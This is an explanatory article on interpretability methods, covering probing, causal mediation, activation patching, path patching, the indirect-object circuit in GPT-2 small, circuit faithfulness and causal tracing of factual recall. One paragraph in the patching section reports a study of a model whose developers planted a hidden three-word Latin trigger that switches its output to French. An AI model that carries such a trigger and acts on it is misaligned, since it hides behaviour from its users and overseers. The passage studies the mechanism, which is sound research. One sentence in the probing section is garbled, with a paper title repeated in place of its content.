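# Causal tracing and sparse feature circuits: how researchers locate facts and behaviours inside language models

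## What does it mean to locate knowledge in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside such networks. Much of this work is localisation, which means finding the internal parts of a model that produce a given fact or behaviour. Causal tracing, a method from 2022, locates facts by damaging a model's input and then restoring its internal values one place at a time. Sparse feature circuits, a later method, split those internal values into smaller learned pieces and map how the pieces combine. In *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write that a key goal of much work in the field is to locate these parts precisely and support the results with causal checks.

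Researchers want to locate facts in language models partly because an engineer could correct a fact that was stored in one known place. But people use "locate" for several different claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. To tell these claims apart, readers need to know roughly how a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

### From prompt to prediction

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose expected continuation is "Seattle". The prompt doesn't name the city, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training.

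Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers, the list has 1,600 entries. From then on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds two contributions to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

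Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads, and $m$ comes from its MLP. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a weight for each position up to and including the current one, then adds a weighted sum of what it extracts from them. The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The activation of any of these components is its value on a particular input.

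Since layers only ever add, the last vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that later components wrote. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as the property that makes transformers tractable: a researcher can ask what one contribution did. (Rescaling steps between layers complicate the sum a little.)

At the final position the model converts the residual stream into one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives probabilities. The total cancels when one compares two candidates, so

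$$\frac{p(\text{Seattle})}{p(\text{Paris})} = e^{\,z_{\text{Seattle}} - z_{\text{Paris}}}$$

where $z$ is a logit. The exponent is the logit difference, a common yardstick in this research.

Information in such a model flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The vector at "Space" therefore contains nothing about "Needle", and the model can first combine the full name at the last token of the subject. It predicts the city later, at "downtown". An MLP might add the city while processing the name, with attention heads then carrying it forward. Alternatively, the heads might carry the name forward and a later MLP might supply the city. Meng and colleagues' tracing experiments favour the first route.

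Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). A model counts as having the fact if it predicts the object when prompted with the subject and relation. This notion of knowledge is thin but measurable. A behaviour is a broader concept, a measurable tendency in the output over many inputs, such as giving "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys".

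### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that the Space Needle fact is in the MLP of layer 17 might mean that an observer could work out "Seattle" from that layer's activations alone. They might mean that changing the layer's activation changes the answer. They might mean that the layer's weights store the association between the landmark and the city. Or they might mean that layer 17 is the best place to edit the model so that it says "Paris" from now on.

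One of these claims can easily be true without the others. An attention head that carries "Seattle" forward would have a large effect on the answer even if its weights held nothing about Seattle. Activations last only while the model processes one input, whereas storage is a claim about weights, which persist. Meng and colleagues tested the two separately, first tracing activations and then altering weights. The claim about editing is comparative, so testing it requires editing other sites too. Barez and colleagues warn that finding and causally validating a mechanism does not automatically give researchers control over the behaviour. They add that transformers can hold the same information in many components, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

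### What a probe can and cannot establish

Probing tests whether information can be read from a model's activations. A researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as the tense of the main verb from them. High accuracy means the property is decodable at that layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, identifies its main limitation as the disconnect between the probe and the model. The two are trained on different tasks, and the procedure doesn't check whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

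A probe's accuracy can also be misleading, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in which researchers give the words random labels, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. They called the difference selectivity. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity, and more complex probes tend to have low selectivity. But even high selectivity shows only that the information is present.

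*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows that probes can recover information that is useless for the task a model was trained on. The researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started a similar model from random word vectors, accuracy fell to about 61%.

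One remedy is to remove the property and test whether the model's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's activations, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

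| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect phrase boundaries in BERT's representations far more often than guessing would, yet erasing them did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the harm caused by erasing the property. The result applies only to the representation just before word prediction, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the target word from BERT, as its training does, erasing the boundaries lowered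 accuracy by about a point.

Probes do sometimes find what a model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues nudged a model's activations in the direction a probe suggested and improved its verb agreement. The trouble is that the probe's score does not say which case one is in, and this holds for newer models too. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured both things in four models, asking whether *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026)

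A model's linear directions for a concept's parent in a hierarchy can also influence its word predictions. Accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. Llama 3.1 8B scored fairly well on both decodability and influence, while in Qwen3 14B the parent could often be decoded along directions that barely changed the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features best aligned with its weights need not be the ones the model uses.

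A failed probe also doesn't show that a site has no effect on a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the positions covering the objects influenced the predicted count, although a probe could hardly read the count there. In the final layer, a probe read the count accurately, but changing those positions had no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes for detection and to suggest hypotheses, and interventions to test those hypotheses.

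### Direct and indirect effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X=x)$ for setting a variable $X$ to the value $x$, regardless of what would normally determine it. This differs from observing that $X$ equals $x$. People who take aspirin often have headaches, but making someone take aspirin does not give them a headache. Intervening on a model's activation is a $do$ operation, while a probe uses only observations.

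Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first presented in 2001, defines how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. In his example a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease as well. Let $x$ stand for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment, and let $Z_x$ be the aspirin a patient would take under treatment. With $Y$ as the outcome:

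- The total effect is $Y_x - Y_{x^*}$, the outcome with the drug minus the outcome without it.
- The natural direct effect is $Y_{x,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$. Give the drug, but keep aspirin at the level the patient would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is $Y_{x^*,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$. Withhold the drug, but give the patient the aspirin they would have taken on it.

Holding variables constant can isolate a direct effect but not an indirect one, because no variable can be held constant to block the direct path. Pearl's definition solves this by setting the mediator to the value it would have under the other condition. In medicine that value is hard to obtain, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. With a language model, a researcher can easily run both inputs, record every activation and copy any of them from one run to the other.

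Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but may not in nonlinear ones. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's direct effect is zero, and if aspirin alone does nothing, its indirect effect is zero too, yet the treated patient recovers. Similarly, a component of a model could show no effect by itself and still be indispensable in combination with others.

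### First use: gender bias

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this framework to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. For one of their prompts, "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set one neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". A neuron here is a single entry in a layer's vector at the profession word.

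They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. In a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights it was 0.12, so the bias comes from training. Professions stereotyped as female raise the averages considerably. In GPT-2 small, the effect was 129 for those professions and 15 for the ones stereotyped as male.

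In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons together had the same effect as changing all of them. More than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This is not very surprising, because "nurse" and "man" initially differ only in their embeddings, so swapping enough of the embedding amounts to swapping the word. A large indirect effect at a site shows that the relevant difference passes through it, but not that the model computes anything there.

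The neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, but changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy. Some of the gap may come from how the effect is measured, because influences that add in logits multiply in a probability ratio. If a hundred neurons each raised the ratio by 5%, their separate effects would sum to 5, but together they would raise it about 130-fold.

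For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" fits the stereotype and "was screaming" goes against it. The intervention changed "she" to "he". Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads together matched the effect of all of them, and the first six the search selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Here the separate effects did nearly add up. The effects were small, though, and the main analysis left out sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest, which raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

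### Second use: verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied the same analysis to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They switched the subject between singular and plural and measured the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some structures the verb directly follows the subject ("The athlete confuses"), while in others adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separate them ("The mother behind the cars approves").

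When the subject and verb were adjacent, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 depending on model size, though larger models did not reliably have larger effects. Effects were close to zero in models with random weights. Putting a phrase with another noun between the subject and verb, such as "behind the cars", lowered the effects, while putting an adverb there raised them, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming.

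Finlayson and colleagues then took the 5% of neurons with the largest indirect effects in each layer. When the verb directly followed the subject, these effects kept growing towards the top of the model. When even one word came between them, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. The researchers infer that the model has two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement.

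The layout of a transformer suggests a simpler explanation for part of this. If the altered neurons are at the subject's position, as they were at the profession word in the gender experiments, then in sentences where the verb directly follows the subject, they are also where the model makes its prediction. A change in the top layer then feeds straight into the answer. When another word comes between subject and verb, only attention can carry the change to the final position, so a change at the subject after the last attention step has no effect. The two curves would then differ even if the model handled agreement the same way in both kinds of sentence.

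They also checked whether different structures rely on the same neurons. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, structures that are more alike grammatically shared more neurons. They displayed that layer because it fitted the expected pattern best, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. They found no consistent pattern in the attention heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that causal studies since then have largely not explored whether different constructions share individual heads, and investigates this with interventions rather than probes.

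## How does activation patching measure a component's effect?

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. The gender and agreement experiments did this to neurons and attention heads. It works the same way for an MLP, a whole residual stream vector or a group of components. Researchers have to make several choices when they run it, and different reasonable choices can lead them to identify different parts of the same model.

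### Three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. Clean run: the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. Corrupted run: the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. Patched run: the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. The model recomputes everything downstream.

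The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest. Suppose the logit difference, Paris minus Rome, is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.5 + 2}{4 + 2} = 75\%$$

The odds are about 55 to 1 for Paris in the clean run and about 7 to 1 for Rome in the corrupted run. The patch alone shifts the corrupted run's odds to about 12 to 1 for Paris.

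Different components' scores can add up to well over 100%, so the 75% isn't a share of a fixed total. For example, if one component writes the landmark's city and a later one carries it to the final position, restoring either could recover most of the difference. Scores can also be negative.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to an 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had planted a hidden trigger in its training data, three Latin words that make it switch from English to French. Restoring the last layer's MLP recovered 62% of the difference, while no attention head in the early layers they examined recovered more than about 3%. Most MLPs in between scored from −5% to −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these negative scores to the mismatch between one clean activation and its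 corrupted surroundings, rather than concluding that the MLPs suppress French.

### Restoring versus corrupting

A researcher can also patch in the other direction, inserting a corrupted value into the clean run to measure how much the logit difference falls. Suppose that doing this to the component above lowers the logit difference only from 4 to 3. Patching in the component's clean value then restores 75% of the gap between the two runs, but patching in its corrupted value removes only 17%. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain how both numbers can be right, using two toy models in which components A and B feed a component C that produces the answer.

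| Toy model | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C works if either A or B is clean | The right answer returns | Nothing changes, because B is still clean |
| C works only if both A and B are clean | Nothing changes, because B is still corrupted | The right answer is lost |

Where either component suffices, only restoring reveals A and B individually. Where C needs both, only corrupting does. Restoring tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting tests whether it is necessary to keep it. (Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising, although neither requires random noise.)

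A null result is therefore easy to misread. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that explains these techniques to non-experts, gives the rule that an unchanged output means the relevant information lies elsewhere. That would be wrong for A in the second toy model.

Positive results can also mislead, because a late component can score 100% by using work that earlier components did. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting any of these parts makes the model lose the answer, but restoring a single part recovers it only if that part is the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects both words.

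Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre reveals components that handle the landmark, while changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" reveals components that select which attribute to recall. A component that has the same activation on both prompts will show no effect, even if the model depends on it heavily.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component, so it can't show which connection matters. Path patching changes a component's value along chosen routes only. Take a model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

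$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. To test whether layer 1 uses layer 0's output, a researcher replaces only the first $x$, which is inside both functions, with another input. Ordinary patching of $f_0$ would also change the second term, $f_0(x)$, which bypasses layer 1.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild* to test whether one attention head, the sender, directly affects a receiver, such as another head or the logits. They first run both prompts and save the activations. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the other prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, and record the receiver's input. Finally, they run the original prompt again, give the receiver that recorded input and let the rest of the model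 respond normally. Because the other heads were frozen, the change can't have reached the receiver through them, though it may have passed through MLPs.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended this to any set of paths. The researcher hypothesises which paths matter, then feeds a different input through all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change. The team tested a standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In a small two-layer model, the account's three simple paths explained only 28.2% of these heads' effect. Revising the paths, mainly by letting the heads also read tokens through the first layer, raised this to 48.6%. The standard account was badly incomplete rather than wrong, which attention patterns alone would not have revealed.

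### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. Across 100,000 examples, the model's average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), one of many later studies that use the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model.

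For the other prompt, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar but leaves no right answer. They worked backwards from the logits, first looking for the heads that affect the output directly, then for the heads that affect those. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
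|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the final position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
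| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are removed |

Several experiments support these roles. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads carried mostly the names' positions rather than the names themselves. Replacing these heads' activations with those from sentences with random names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Using activations from sentences with the two names' positions swapped lowered it to −0.99, which means the model preferred "John".

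The account also predicts that the model will struggle when both names appear twice. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They suspect that the model developed these backups because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they didn't test this. A head can therefore produce most of an effect in normal operation and still seem unimportant when a researcher removes it.

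Their circuit covers attention heads only. They left the MLPs in place, and removing every MLP after the first layer made the model favour the wrong name.

### Noise or a matched prompt

Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings, as causal tracing does to the subject of a factual prompt. Others swap in a comparable word. Zhang and Nanda compared these methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, which answered about half of them correctly. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was barely visible when they swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. However, swapping gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

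In the IOI circuit, adding noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information, since the model was never trained on such inputs. On clean prompts, the name mover heads place 58% of their attention on the indirect object. If the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", they switch to the other name and otherwise behave as before. But when Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a name swap.

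Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts where possible, and noise where no comparable word of the same token length exists. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model can sometimes still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than causal tracing uses.

Researchers using matched prompts must still choose which words to change. Patching missed most of the three name movers when Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they instead changed the two names in the opening clause.

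### Probability or logit difference

Raising a logit by 2 can increase a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A component's effect on probability therefore depends heavily on what the rest of the model is doing. In factual experiments with swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference.

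Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. After the IOI swap, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to stand out from the other heads, but both stood out when the effect was measured by logit difference.

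But the logit difference can also mislead. Suppose a patch in the Eiffel Tower example only damaged the model, leaving Paris and Rome equally likely. The logit difference would rise from −2 to 0, a recovery of 33%, even though the model had recalled nothing about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust this measure most, but advise checking whether the right answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell.

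### One layer or several

Restoring several neighbouring layers together also makes the peak effect easier to see. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the prompt with noise and measuring the change in the answer's probability. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

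The layers in a window may together have an effect that none has alone, or restoring them together may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the result measures the effect of the whole window and doesn't show that the layer at its centre is important.

### Does the circuit do the job alone?

Patching components one at a time suggests a circuit. To test it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure what performance remains. They need something to put in place of the missing activations:

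- Zero ablation sets them to zero. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, and later components may rely on the usual average.
- Mean ablation uses an average over many prompts, which removes what varies between the prompts but keeps what they share.
- Resampled ablation copies the value from another prompt, often a matched one.

The choice of ablation partly determines which parts of the task the circuit has to perform. With zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include the components that make the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select the right name.

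Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to show that the choice of ablation can change which connections count as part of a circuit. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. It counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with identical information from another prompt.

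Faithfulness is the share of performance that survives the ablation. Mueller and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. If the whole model scores 4, the fully ablated model −2 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 90%. Wang and colleagues didn't subtract the fully ablated baseline. Their circuit fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so they reported 87%.

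Miller and colleagues found that this 87% depends heavily on the procedure. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every token position instead of leaving them intact at the positions the circuit specifies. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it, and the median was well over 100% when the ablation also followed the circuit's specified positions. This result is awkward because that procedure best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

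The result also depends on whether researchers average the scores before or after dividing. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Results also varied widely across individual IOI prompts, so the circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

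A faithfulness score above 1 (100%) often means that the circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. The first circuit outperforms the full model, so it describes that model poorly.

### Is anything missing or superfluous?

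A faithful circuit can still miss a redundant route. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and either suffices, one copy alone scores 100%. Completeness tests for this by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact:

$$\text{completeness score} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M \setminus C$ is the model without the circuit, and a low score is good. If the model above still has a logit difference of 1 without the circuit, the score is 3/6, or 50%. Removing a circuit with 90% faithfulness would then leave half the behaviour intact.

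Wang and colleagues also used a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to behave alike after both lose any subset $K$ of the circuit's heads. The gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$, where $F$ is the average logit difference, should therefore be small. It stayed small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for damaging combinations, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score, and they couldn't explain most of those combinations. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit, but failed even the easier completeness tests. Someone choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete one.

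Patching in both directions can reveal components that one direction misses. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that most circuit-finding methods only insert corrupted values, and so overlook interchangeable components. On IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, they built circuits using both directions and compared them with circuits of the same size built by corrupting alone. Removing the combined circuits did more damage, while faithfulness was about the same. In the IOI circuit, interchangeable connections almost always came from heads with the same function, while connections that the model needed together typically came from heads with different functions.

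Minimality asks whether every part of the circuit earns its place. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

For example, after the other three S-inhibition heads had been removed, taking out head 9 of layer 7 lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24, a drop equal to 19% of the model's original score. Every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed the test, but for two of the backup heads the change was only about 1%.

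The measured size of a circuit also depends on how much faithfulness a researcher requires. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, a study of models that process speech and text, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) kept the smallest circuit that exceeded 80% faithfulness. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) shows that the choice of threshold can change which of two models has the smaller circuit. On IOI, an ordinary model needed 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness and 16,000 to reach 95%, while a model trained to resist adversarial inputs needed 1,000 and 2,000.

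## Where does causal tracing place the recall of facts?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, the noise-based form of activation patching, to find which internal states of GPT-2 XL carry a fact from the subject of a sentence to the prediction. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact while the model processes the last token of the subject. Later studies have refined this conclusion, disputed parts of it and tested it on other kinds of model.

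### Tracing a thousand facts

Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, giving the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. They then added Gaussian noise only to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in general. Over ten draws of noise per prompt, the average probability fell to about 8.5%. They report this drop, the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points.

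The researchers then restored one residual stream vector at a time, for every token at each of the 48 layers, and measured how much each restoration raised the probability of the right answer. They averaged these indirect effects over the 1,000 facts to produce a grid by token position and layer.

Two regions of the grid had large effects. The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the last layers. An effect there was inevitable, because the model computes its prediction from the top vector at that position, so restoring this vector restores the answer completely. The early site is at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues present it as a new discovery. Its effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single vector raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the total effect.

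The best layer seems to vary between facts. When the researchers picked the most effective vector at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the average probability rose to 19.5%, a gain of 11 points instead of 8.7. (Picking a maximum from noisy measurements always inflates it somewhat, so this comparison exaggerates the variation.)

The vector at layer 15 contains the output of every earlier layer, so restoring it doesn't show which component produced the effect. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, and restoring ten attention layers around layer 32 gained about 8 points.

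The MLP peak was at layer 17, but this is only the middle of a window that runs from layer 13 to layer 22. The peak nearly vanished when Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects instead of adding noise.

### Freezing the MLPs

Another experiment tested whether the MLPs' computation is necessary. Meng and colleagues again restored a clean residual stream vector at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs there at their values from the corrupted run. The restored information could still move through attention and along the residual stream, but the MLPs at that token could no longer process it.

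Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect under this treatment, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. So a clean vector from a low layer helps only if the middle MLPs can process it, while a vector from a higher layer already includes the results of that processing. This is better evidence for computation in the MLPs than a large indirect effect alone. However, the frozen outputs come from a garbled subject, so they may push the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing information about the right one.

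Meng and colleagues based their localised factual association hypothesis on these results. Under this hypothesis, each middle-layer MLP takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties of that subject. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. Recall therefore takes place in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store any given fact equally well. They tested the claim about storage by editing the weights of a single MLP, using a method they call ROME.

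Some prompts differ from the average pattern. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. In one about where Madame de Montesson died, it seemed to be "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than a memory of her. In another case, the model seemed to guess that a musician played the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt. A correct completion therefore does not guarantee that the model recalled anything about the subject.

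### How the answer leaves the subject

Causal tracing identifies vectors that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show how the model extracts the answer from them. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines that step in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each model.

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity, which gives the blocked tokens a weight of zero. If only one layer were blocked, information could still pass through other layers, so the experiments blocked windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

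Stopping the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier ones. The last position therefore takes in the relation before the subject, whichever the prompt mentions first.

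Geva and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to find out what the subject's vector contains by then. They multiplied the vector by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into logits, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens at the last subject position were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, far more than at other positions.

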